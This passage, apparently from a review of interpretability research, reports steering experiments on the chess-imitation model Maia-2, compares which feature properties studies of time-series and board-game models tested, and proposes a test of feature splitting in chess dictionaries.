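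In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested steering on Maia-2, which predicts the move that a human of a given rating would play. They chose positions in which the model blundered when imitating weak players but found the best move when imitating strong ones. When the model imitated players rated below 1200, strengthening features related to the threat or tactic in the position raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random steering. Retraining the model's final layer reached 82.8%, but required the correct moves as training data.

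### Which properties the studies tested

| Property | Time-series models | Board-game models |
|---|---|---|
| Single meaning | Correlations with patterns; ratings by clinicians | Comparison with the true board |
| Steering | Ablation only | Tested with a random control in Maia-2 |
| Splitting | Not tested | Proposed as an explanation, not traced |
| Universality | Compared across five clinical networks | Not tested |
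| Connections | Not tested | Measured in Leela |

Feature splitting would be easy to test in board games. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features, and the larger ones scored higher on coverage and reconstruction even when standard measures showed no difference. But the researchers did not trace features from one size to the other. One test would be to check whether the larger dictionary replaces the smaller one's feature for "knight on f3" with several features, each for a different arrangement of the surrounding pieces.
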